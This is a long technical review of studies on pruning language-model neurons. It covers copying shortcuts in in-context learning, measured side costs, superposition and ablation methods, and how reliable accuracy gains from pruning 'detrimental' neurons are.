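| OPT-350M, capitals | 24% | 23% | 30% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT2-Small, antonyms | 6% | 8% | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT2-Small, capitals | 24% | 34% | 37% | 45% | 53% |
| Bloom-560M, capitals | 76% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 81% |

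Pruning the same percentage of neurons at random usually did nothing. The exception was GPT2-Small on capital letters, where random pruning produced 10 of the 29 points gained, so part of that improvement has little to do with copying. IG on the top probability came close to the full method for antonyms in GPT2-Small and matched it with two examples, at 29%, but it was much worse in OPT-350M. When the model copies, its top answer is the copied label, so this score and the full method's partly measure the same thing.

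Fine-tuning the models on vowel counting, by contrast, didn't help with the word-form tasks. Pruning neurons chosen with antonyms or with a task that matches people to their languages did help, though usually less than pruning those chosen with vowel counting. This supports the idea that the tasks share a mechanism, but the researchers don't report whether they select the same neurons.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used a different method to find related neurons. They gave Qwen3-4B worked examples of pseudoscientific rules and looked in the last third of the model for neurons that became more active because of the examples and favoured the false answer. On 209 rules not used in the search, they replaced these neurons' activations with the ones recorded without the examples. The true answer gained 0.024 on the false one with 5 neurons replaced and 0.069 with 50,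 while replacing matched random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers caution that the neurons may not be specific to in-context learning. The model was also working out a rule from the examples and applying it to a new case, which is more useful than repeating a label and is what the user wants when the examples are true.

### Whether a repeated label is a copy

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give one of the labels for reasons other than copying, such as misreading the pattern. In the octopus prompt, for example, a model that counts each vowel letter only once finds an "o" and a "u" and answers 2. That is also the label for "Dolphin", so the definition classes the answer as a copying error even though the model did count.

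A wrong answer can also match a label by chance. A model that picks at random from the seven wrong numbers between 1 and 8 would match one of the two labels 2/7 of the time, or 29%. With two examples, the measured share of errors that matched a label ranged from 38% in OPT-1.3B to 78% in OPT-350M, with Llama3-8B at 50%. As a rough estimate, about a third of OPT-1.3B's apparent copying errors and 60% of Llama3-8B's would be real copies. The true shares could be lower if both labels and guesses cluster around common counts such as 2 and 3. The score averages over all these prompts, so it may pick up neurons that support guessing or miscounting as well as copying.

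The definition does not work at all for film-review sentiment, another of the study's tests, because once both labels are in the prompt, a wrong answer will match one of them however the model reached it.

Copying also matters less in some tasks. In one task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, Llama3-8B has to count the objects in a sentence. The table shows the share of its errors that were copying errors.

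| Examples in the prompt | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 19% | 12% |
| 4 | 24% | 15% |

These relative reductions are sizeable, but at least three-quarters of the errors before pruning had another cause. If the number of other errors stayed the same, removing this much copying would cut total errors by about 6% with one example and 11% with four. Any larger gain in accuracy on this task must come from another effect of the pruning.

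### The measured side costs

Ali and colleagues checked the pruned models for damage more thoroughly than most studies of this kind. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They also used RULER, which tests whether a model can retrieve specific items hidden in a long text.

| Check | Model | Before | After |
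|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | GPT2-Small | 25.188 | 25.548 |
| WikiText perplexity | OPT-2.7B | 11.757 | 11.758 |
| WikiText perplexity | Llama2-7B | 6.542 | 6.549 |
| WikiText perplexity | Llama3-8B | 5.184 | 5.819 |
| MMLU, humanities | Llama3-8B | 55.01% | 54.86% |
| MMLU, social sciences | Llama3-8B | 70.78% | 70.48% |
| RULER retrieval, average | Llama-3.1 Instruct | 98.4% | 98.2% |
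| RULER retrieval, 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1 Instruct | 92.6% | 92.1% |

Perplexity rose by less than 2% in nine of the ten models. Pruning raised OPT-2.7B's accuracy on capital letters with two examples from 72% to 93%, with almost no increase in perplexity. In Llama3-8B, however, perplexity rose by 12%, which means the model gives the actual next token about 11% less probability on average (using the geometric mean). The paper describes the degradation across all the models as minimal, which is hard to accept for Llama3-8B. It doesn't give the block or the pruning rate for any Llama model, so it's unclear whether Llama3-8B lost more neurons than the others or more important ones.

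One possible reason is that suppressing copying can itself raise perplexity. *To Copy or Not to Copy*, a 2026 study of three other small models, compared pushing a model to copy from its context with pushing it to answer from memory. Inducing copying barely raised perplexity, while forcing recall required a strong intervention and made perplexity spike sharply. However, that study steered activations rather than pruning neurons, and most of the models in the copying-neuron study show no such spike.

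The MMLU results are reassuring for the Llama models, where no subject area changed by more than 0.3 points. They are almost uninformative for the smaller GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models, which score between 21% and 27% before and after pruning. MMLU questions have four options, so these models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing and had little accuracy to lose. GPT2-Small's gain of 2.1 points in social sciences, which the paper presents as an improvement, comes with a loss of 2.5 points in the "other" category.

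When GPT-4 Turbo judged open-ended answers, the pruned Llama 2 won 51.5% of comparisons with the original. This suggests that pruning did not lower the overall quality of its writing.

### What these checks would miss

The checks use different models. Llama3-8B has the high perplexity, but the long-context results come from Llama-3.1 and Llama 2, and the open-ended answers from Llama 2. The good retrieval scores therefore don't show that Llama3-8B, the model with the clearest damage, can still retrieve. The study also doesn't report how random pruning affects perplexity or MMLU, so the damage could come from removing these particular neurons or from removing any neurons in that block.

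Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right a flip. They found that flips increased steadily as they pruned more of Llama2-13B's weights, even while its MMLU accuracy barely changed. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a disturbance changes those answers more often, sometimes to the right option. Flips in the two directions can therefore roughly cancel. Perplexity can hide changes too, because it depends on the average log probability of the tokens, and equal rises and falls in log probability leave that average unchanged.

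Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how often compression changes which questions a model gets right, using 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models. In a typical comparison on MMLU, one model was right and the other wrong on 14% of the questions. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal accuracy, the two models still got different questions right. Most compression adjusts weights throughout a model, so pruning a few neurons in one block may cause far fewer of these changes. Still, a change of 0.3 points in MMLU accuracy doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

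Retrieval tests cover only one kind of useful copying, the reproduction of short, distinctive items. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) finds that even leading models make mistakes when they have to reproduce long passages exactly, and make more of them when the text is longer or more repetitive. A model could get worse at this and still score 98% on retrieval. Ali and colleagues have some evidence against such a loss. After pruning, the copying scores of three Llama models rose by one to five points on ICLEval, a benchmark that includes exact copying.

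Pruning could also make a model worse at recognising repetition. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that become more active when text starts repeating. They then gave the model ten examples in the prompt and asked it to distinguish patterned sequences, such as "XHXH", from random ones. Zeroing 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced the share of patterned sequences it recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle layers reduced it by at most 7 points. The model also got better at identifying random sequences, so part of the drop may come from a greater tendency to label sequences as random.

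On film reviews, the same cut in the late layers lowered the model's score only from 0.889 to 0.857. It hurt translation more. Ali and colleagues pruned different neurons, and the gains on the 18 tasks make a similar collapse unlikely in their case. But this example shows that a standard classification test can reveal little about damage to pattern recognition.

Models that get better at in-context learning can also become easier to mislead. Li and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models scored higher on ICLEval but were slightly more likely to follow false examples. Training methods designed to improve in-context learning lowered accuracy on prompts with false examples by up to 15 points. Pruning the copying neurons also raised ICLEval scores, but Ali and colleagues didn't test whether it made the models easier to mislead.

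## Why zeroing a shared neuron discards knowledge and adds noise

Pruning can damage abilities unrelated to the shortcut, because models often use one neuron for several features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Models usually represent a feature as a direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to show how this sharing works.

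### How features share units

Their basic network has to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The input x has one entry per feature. Each entry is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h is the compressed version, b is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction.

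Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features and only two hidden units. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are units is called superposition, and it never occurred in a network without the ReLU.

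Storing an extra feature lets the network predict it, but its direction overlaps with those of the other features, so each feature slightly alters the readings of the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. This is usually tolerable because rare features seldom occur together. If three independent features are each present 5% of the time, then in about 95% of the cases where any are present, only one is. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes any negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b removes small positive interference.

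A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two features.

### Three features in two units

For three equally common and equally important features in two units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

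f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−½, √3/2)

f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Let b be zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others, and the ReLU turns −½ into 0, so a feature that appears alone is recovered exactly. If features 1 and 2 appear together, each is recovered as 0.5 instead of 1, because sharing makes each subtract ½ from the other.

The table shows the readings for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order, before and after deleting a unit.

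| Feature present | Both units intact | Unit 1 deleted | Unit 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Suppose feature 1 is the shortcut and we delete unit 1 to remove it. Feature 1 disappears as intended, but we also lose knowledge, because unit 1 supplied a quarter of the reading for each of features 2 and 3, which fall from 1 to 0.75.

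Now suppose feature 2 is the shortcut and we delete unit 2. Feature 2 falls to 0.25. But an input that contains only feature 3 now reads 0.25 on feature 3 and 0.25 on feature 2, which isn't there. This is new noise, and it appears because unit 2 had been cancelling interference from unit 1:

f₂ · f₃ = (−½)(−½) + (√3/2)(−√3/2) = ¼ − ¾ = −½

Without unit 2, only the +¼ remains, and the ReLU passes it because it is positive. The network's output no longer distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3.

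Integrated gradients scores, which here equal the drop from zeroing a unit, don't reveal either problem. On inputs with feature 1, unit 1 scores 1 and unit 2 scores 0, so unit 1 appears to serve only feature 1. On inputs with feature 2, unit 2 scores 0.75 and unit 1 scores 0.25, so anyone pruning by score would choose unit 2 and add the noise.

We could instead remove the direction f₂ from h and leave both units in place. That eliminates feature 2 completely and adds no noise, but features 1 and 3 still fall to 0.75 because their directions overlap with f₂.

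This example is only an illustration, because its hidden units have no activation function and we could rotate all three directions together without changing what the intact network does. Real MLP neurons do have an activation function, which makes individual neurons matter. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden units. Some neurons in these networks served a single feature, while others in the same layer served several. In one case, three features shared two neurons in a binary code. If the code is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), zeroing the first neuron discards knowledge by erasing the first feature, and adds noise by making the third look exactly like the second.

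Cancelling neurons also appeared in a network trained to compute absolute values. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −½ from two features and outgoing weights of ½ and 2 to the matching outputs. When the first feature is 1 and the second is absent, the neuron's activation is 2. It then adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0. Pruning that other neuron would make the second output badly wrong every time the first feature appears.

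Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy networks show that pruning a shared neuron can cause these two kinds of damage, but not how large the damage is in a language model.

### When zero is an unusual value

The noise in the triangle appears even though zero is a normal value for unit 2, which is at zero whenever feature 1 appears alone. Pruning does a third kind of damage if a neuron's activation is rarely near zero. Suppose a neuron sits at 3 on 90% of text and rises to 4 when its feature is present. Zeroing it discards the information in the difference between 3 and 4. It also subtracts at least 3 × v from the running state at every position, so later layers receive input unlike anything they had in training. Fixing the activation at 3 would discard the same information but disturb the later layers much less.

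Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the disturbance "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another, or put the model in a state that no training text produced. The first happens in the triangle. With unit 2 zeroed, feature 3 alone gives the state (−½, 0), which is the intact network's state when features 2 and 3 are both present at half strength.

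Researchers use several replacement values to separate the loss of knowledge from the added noise. The last column shows how each value would affect the neuron whose activation is 3 or 4.

| Method | Replacement value | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of texts | 3.1 |
| Resampling | The value from a different input | 3 or 4 |
| Peak ablation | The most common value | 3 |

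The mean isn't always a value the neuron normally takes either. A neuron whose activation is −2 on half of all text and 2 on the other half has a mean activation of 0, a value it never has.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) compared the four methods by replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly with half of the neurons replaced. The resampling column covers replacement values taken from random characters, random tokens and unrelated generated text.

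| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 55.05% | 44.54% | 42.39% | 41.77% | 25.97–29.90% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05% | 51.30% | 49.71% | 48.03% | 17.93–27.01% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04% | 52.55% | 51.10% | 48.69% | 16.10–24.83% |

Mistral lost 12.0 points when neurons were replaced with zeros and 8.8 when they were replaced with peak values, so about a quarter of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of value. Resampling did the most harm, presumably because it inserts information about another text. This ranking doesn't hold for every model. With 90% of neurons replaced, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peak values, and in an image model the choice between zero, mean and peak made no significant difference.

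These were attention neurons, the individual entries of the vectors that attention heads produce. Most of them centre on zero, so zeroing them disrupts the model fairly little. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons, which are harder to analyse because their activation function favours positive values, so the differences could be larger for those neurons.

Li and Janson found a much bigger effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each attention head and each whole MLP layer, they searched for the constant that raised the loss least when it replaced the component's output. For the median component, this constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as zeroing did, 33.0% as much as using the mean did, and 17.7% as much as resampling did. Nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing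 a typical component was therefore spoofing.

That figure probably overstates the problem for pruning. Silencing a whole layer is a much larger change than silencing a neuron, and Li and Janson fitted each constant to one narrow kind of sentence, whereas a constant used for permanent pruning has to work for all text. Their result still matters for the scores, since with a baseline of zero, a neuron can score highly because zero is an unusual value for it, even if it carries little information about the shortcut. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with their means.

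An engineer can make an activation fixed at a constant c permanent as easily as a zeroed one, by deleting the neuron and adding c × v to the layer's constant term. If the model lacks such a term, the engineer can create one. But a better constant reduces only the third harm. In the triangle, unit 2's mean and peak activations are both zero, so mean and peak ablation produce the same noise as deletion.

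### How much neurons share in real models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. For 21 compound words such as "social security", they found many early-layer neurons that seemed to pick out the compound almost perfectly and ignore the same words in other combinations. On a much wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

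A model can still recognise a compound by combining several neurons that each also respond to other text. For example, three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security". Their other triggers differed, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Pruning one of the three would weaken this signal and the signals for all the other phrases that use that neuron.

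Gurnee and colleagues infer from the size of the weights and biases that the first quarter of MLP layers relies on superposition substantially more than the rest. The search for copying neurons often led to the first block, where neurons are probably shared most heavily. Pruning that block in GPT2-Small barely raised perplexity, so removing heavily shared neurons evidently doesn't always raise perplexity much on average text.

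Someone who reads only the passages that activate a neuron most can easily miss that the neuron is shared. For one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on the same fragment of German words, but the neuron also responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in their toy networks, where many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Geva and colleagues may have undercounted the patterns per neuron because they looked only at the passages that activated each neuron most.

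Automated explanations give a broader but less direct view. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then scored how well the descriptions accounted for the activations. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

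The other 299 may not all be polysemantic. OpenAI gives this as one possible reason for their lower scores, but a neuron could also represent a single concept that people have no word for, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. The high scores need caution too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that pruning a neuron will remove only what the description mentions.

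More recently, Liu and colleagues split a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings and explained each group separately. These explanations matched the activations significantly better than single descriptions did. We would expect this if neurons are polysemantic, but a longer explanation also has more chances to fit.

Measurements of polysemanticity depend heavily on what counts as a separate use. In 2026, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* used a standard score to flag neurons as polysemantic on a dataset built around ambiguous words. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form, such as "bank" in two senses, rather than containing two unrelated concepts. Because of the dataset, that figure isn't an estimate for neurons in general. Overlap was also greater between senses of one word than between synonyms in all nine models, which ranged from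 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

This reduces the amount of real polysemanticity when explaining a neuron, but it is less reassuring when pruning one. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses still has two uses, so pruning it to remove a shortcut about money may also affect sentences about rivers.

The layers with the most sharing also differ between kinds of models. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score a neuron higher when its strongest activations fall into clear clusters with distinct meanings. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, later layers scored substantially higher than earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the opposite in language models, so a rule about which layers are safe to prune in one kind of network may fail in another.

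### Neurons that are unusually costly to prune

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues tested which neurons a model can least afford to lose in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (2025). They treat each row of an MLP weight matrix as a neuron and record its output, before any activation function, on a large amount of text. For most neurons, these outputs roughly follow a bell curve. For a few they don't, and the researchers measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance. After rescaling the outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they compute

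WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's outputs fall below, and φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the standard bell curve. The distance is the average gap between the two. A randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050, while an irregular one had 0.524.

Neurons with a large distance also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. The researchers measure this by taking many pairs of inputs and averaging

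(difference between outputs / median difference) / (difference between inputs / largest difference)

They call neurons with high values entangled. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes entanglement as one neuron separating closely related inputs, which is complementary to, but distinct from, one neuron responding to many concepts.

In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues selected the 3% of neurons with the largest distances in every MLP layer. They then set many of those neurons' individual weights to zero with SparseGPT, a pruning method designed to limit the resulting error. Performance fell far more than when they did the same to a random 3% of neurons. It also fell more than when they chose the neurons with the largest weights or the largest or most variable outputs. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the entangled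 neurons' weights, but not when they did the same to random neurons.

A further experiment suggests that these neurons are hard to prune because they handle many kinds of input. The researchers sorted each layer's inputs into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of the neurons for each cluster. This recovered much of the performance lost by pruning entangled neurons. They also estimated how many bell curves it would take to describe each neuron's outputs, but this number barely predicted how much the neuron benefited from separate copies. So the neurons that hurt performance most when pruned may not be the ones with the most distinct uses.

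Kong and colleagues showed that a small change to the most entangled neurons can harm a model. Without changing any weights, they took the 1% most entangled neurons in each layer and replaced the gate value g · x with zero whenever it was negative. When g · x is −1, for example, this changes Swish(g · x) from about −0.27 to 0. To raise perplexity by as much with the least entangled neurons, they had to alter about 20% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B, 35% in Llama-3.1-8B and 50% in Mistral 7B.

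The two changes also damaged different abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, altering the entangled neurons greatly reduced accuracy on grammar tests but raised the average error on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension by only about 4 points. Altering the 40% least entangled neurons left grammar mostly intact but raised the average error on the other eight tests by about 11 points. Perplexity can therefore show that a cut did harm, but not which ability it damaged.

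### Neurons that cost little to prune

Altering 1% of neurons at random did not appreciably change results on the same eight tests. Random pruning in the copying study also usually left task accuracy unchanged. Many neurons are redundant, at least for what these tests measure, and others serve nearly a single purpose.

Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons mostly in the middle layers. One activated on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use the same keyword. Another responded to French. Zeroing one of these neurons raised the model's loss in the matching context and barely changed it elsewhere, as someone pruning a shortcut would hope.

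Zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The large model may have had backup neurons, like the "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In that case, a cut that does little damage won't remove much of a shortcut either. The researchers also warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one purpose. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and a random sample of text would probably miss a very rare use.

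The triangle helps explain why the damage from pruning varies so much. Deleting a unit lowers a feature's reading by the square of the feature's entry for that unit. For feature 2 and unit 1, that square is ¼. If a feature is spread evenly over all 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT2-Small, deleting 154 of them, as in the copying study, would lower its reading by 5%. If a feature is spread evenly over only three neurons, deleting one lowers its reading by a third. Deleting a random 5% of the layer's neurons would remove at least one of the three for about 14% of such features and leave the other 86% untouched.

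These figures are only a rough guide, because real layers are not linear and neurons selected by a shortcut score are not a random sample. But they show that the same cut can weaken every feature slightly or damage a few badly. If those few are rare, the loss will probably show up only in tests that depend on rare knowledge.

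## Pruning the neurons that matter most to one dataset

The copying score requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because the wrong answer has to be one of the labels in the prompt. For most datasets, nobody knows which shortcuts a model uses. In their study of detrimental neurons, Ali and colleagues tried to choose which neurons to prune without that knowledge. They scored neurons by how strongly they support whatever answer the model gives, removed the highest-scoring ones from one layer, and kept the pruning that gave the best accuracy on ten examples.

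They target "domain-specific mechanisms", which are ways of reaching an answer that worked on earlier data but hurt performance on the new data. The term is broader than "shortcut", because such a mechanism may be sound on the data where the model learned it.

### Scoring neurons by the model's own answer

A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let M be the highest logit for a question. Ali and colleagues apply integrated gradients to M, but they raise the neuron's weight from zero to its actual value ŵ, where earlier methods raised its activation:

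score on one question = ŵ × ∫₀¹ M′(αŵ) dα

If nothing else changes, this equals the drop in M from zeroing the weight. The weight belongs to the gate, so zeroing it sets the neuron's output to zero. The researchers average the score over ten questions. Scoring Llama-3.1-8B took only 4.68 seconds per question, so the code almost certainly scales many neurons together, as Dai and colleagues' code does.

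A score based on the highest logit can rank a neuron that raises every logit equally above one that changes the answer. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 10 and "no" has 9. Neuron A adds 3 to the logit of every word, and neuron B adds 2 to "yes" alone. Removing A lowers the logits to 7 and 6 but leaves all the probabilities the same. Removing B leaves "yes" at 8 and "no" at 9, so the answer changes to "no". But A scores 3 and B scores only 1, because removing B lowers the highest logit from 10 to 9. The copying score reduces this problem by using a gap.

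*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a score based on the right answer's probability among all words in the vocabulary. The researchers silenced the top-scoring neurons and asked the model 300 multiple-choice questions about what kind of thing a name refers to. The right option's probability fell by 98.7% on average, but the wrong options' fell by 81.9%, and on 272 questions all four options became less likely. When they computed the score among the four options only, all four became less likely on 81 questions. Ali and colleagues' score also covers the whole vocabulary, so it may give high scores to neurons that make the model more likely to answer in the right format.

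### Finding the layer by trial

Ali and colleagues argue that some neurons behind a confident answer exploit spurious correlations and so keep the model from reasoning better. Removing these neurons should force the model to rely on something more general.

But we would also expect neurons that do the task well to have high influence. Llama-3.1-8B classifies 88.87% of film reviews correctly, so on most reviews the highest-scoring neurons support a right answer. The researchers accept that pruning will do harm in layers where the influential neurons are essential. They try every layer because the score can't identify which ones those are.

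They describe pruning rates from 5% to 40% in steps of five points, though their algorithm lists rates up to 50%. Combining the eight rates with 32 layers gives 256 candidates. Each candidate removes between 717 and 5,734 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the copying study never removed more than a tenth of a layer.

A neuron therefore counts as detrimental if it scores highly and lies in a layer where pruning raised accuracy. No step checks whether the neuron responds to a spurious feature.

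### Accuracy after pruning

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of four models on multiple-choice tasks, without examples in the prompt. The table gives percent accuracy before and after pruning.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST2) | 88.63 → 93.54 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
| Film reviews, five labels (SST5) | not tested | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
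| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 70.52 → 78.12 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
| Knowledge in many subjects (MMLU) | 44.90 → 49.68 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 63.11 → 63.78 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (Balanced COPA) | 70.80 → 74.40 | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

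Accuracy rose in all 23 comparisons. Random pruning never changed accuracy by more than 0.04 points in the three newer models, but in Llama-2-7B it lowered accuracy from 44.90% to 44.10% on MMLU and from 70.80% to 66.00% on Balanced COPA.

Random pruning is a weaker control than it appears. In 12 of the 18 comparisons on the newer models, it left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, which would be surprising if it had removed a third of a layer. The paper doesn't report how many neurons were removed at random or whether the random cuts went through the same search. A fair control would try 256 random cuts on the same ten examples and test the best one.

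Ali and colleagues also compared pruning with steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. The table shows the best steering result for Llama-2-7B on each task. The last four rows come from XCOPA, a version of the cause-and-effect task in other languages.

| Task | Unpruned | Best steering method | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.90% | 48.23% | 49.68% |
| SST2 | 88.63% | 92.20% | 93.54% |
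| BoolQ | 70.52% | 76.25% | 78.12% |
| XNLI | 63.11% | 64.21% | 63.78% |
| XCOPA, Indonesian | 51.40% | 63.60% | 55.40% |
| XCOPA, Vietnamese | 51.80% | 60.40% | 54.80% |
| XCOPA, Chinese | 62.80% | 70.40% | 68.60% |
| XCOPA, Thai | 50.80% | 53.80% | 50.80% |

Steering did better than pruning in six of the eight XCOPA languages and tied in Swahili and Tamil, where every method stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pruning didn't change the Thai result, although the paper describes its improvements as consistent across all the languages. The comparison somewhat favours steering because it takes the best of several steering methods. Steering also used more data. One of the methods needs about 40 labelled examples and another about 150.

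Fine-tuning on the full training data reached 90.07% on XNLI and 88.75% on BoolQ. Pruning closed less than half of the gap to these scores on BoolQ and almost none of it on XNLI.

### Ten examples for hundreds of candidates

Computing the score takes no labels, but choosing a layer and rate by accuracy requires the right answers to the ten questions. Ali and colleagues nonetheless present the method as working without labels. They call the search data a held-out validation set in one place, but elsewhere write that they search on the same ten examples they use for scoring.

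Accuracy on ten questions can take only eleven values, so many of the 256 candidates must tie, and the paper gives no rule for breaking ties. If no cut affected accuracy and every candidate answered 75% of BoolQ questions correctly, each would have a 0.75¹⁰ chance, or 5.6%, of getting all ten right. On average, about 14 candidates would then get a perfect score by luck.

Other work suggests that such small samples are a poor guide for selection. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, used five examples to choose among up to 16 prompts for retrieving facts. The chosen prompts closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Perez and colleagues ranked prompts by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, because accuracy on so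 few examples would produce ties.

The results in the tables come from separate test questions, so luck in the search can't inflate them. Luck should still make the chosen cuts unreliable, but Ali and colleagues' further tests suggest that they are fairly reliable. On SST2, Llama-2-7B got two of the ten examples wrong before pruning and none after a cut in layer 10. Cutting in that layer also gave the lowest test error, 6.46%, compared with about 11% for the unpruned model. This is good evidence that a cut chosen on the ten examples also works on the test questions, though only for one model and one dataset.

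The researchers also repeated the procedure for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ with five random sets of ten examples. Accuracy averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, which is small next to the gain of more than seven points. Sets of 50 or 100 examples gave slightly lower averages. The pruning rate seems to matter little, since every rate they tested from 10% to 35% gave an accuracy between 80.80% and 82.32%. If many choices of what to prune work about equally well, even a crude search will find a good one.

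The best pruning rate on the test set gave 82.32% accuracy on BoolQ and 92.14% on SST2, almost exactly the headline results for Llama-3.1-8B. Ten examples can't separate rates whose accuracies differ by a point or two, so it is surprising that the search led to the best rate both times. The paper doesn't explain this.

### Removed shortcuts or a fitted model

The gains on these datasets are probably real, but they don't show that pruning removed shortcuts. If the highest-scoring neurons cause shortcut errors, they should be easiest to find using questions the model gets wrong, because the score is based on the answer the model gives. Ali and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B.

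| Examples used | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 75.19% | 88.87% |
| Questions the model gets wrong | 79.81% | 87.50% |
| Random questions | 82.35% | 92.14% |
| Questions the model gets right | 85.25% | 92.14% |

They suggest that wrong answers have many causes besides the neurons they are looking for. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why using the right answers worked. If the search for a cut used the same questions, the unpruned model already answered all of them correctly, so no cut could improve its score. Yet the chosen cut raised accuracy on BoolQ by ten points. Neither removing the causes of errors nor searching for higher accuracy explains this gain well.

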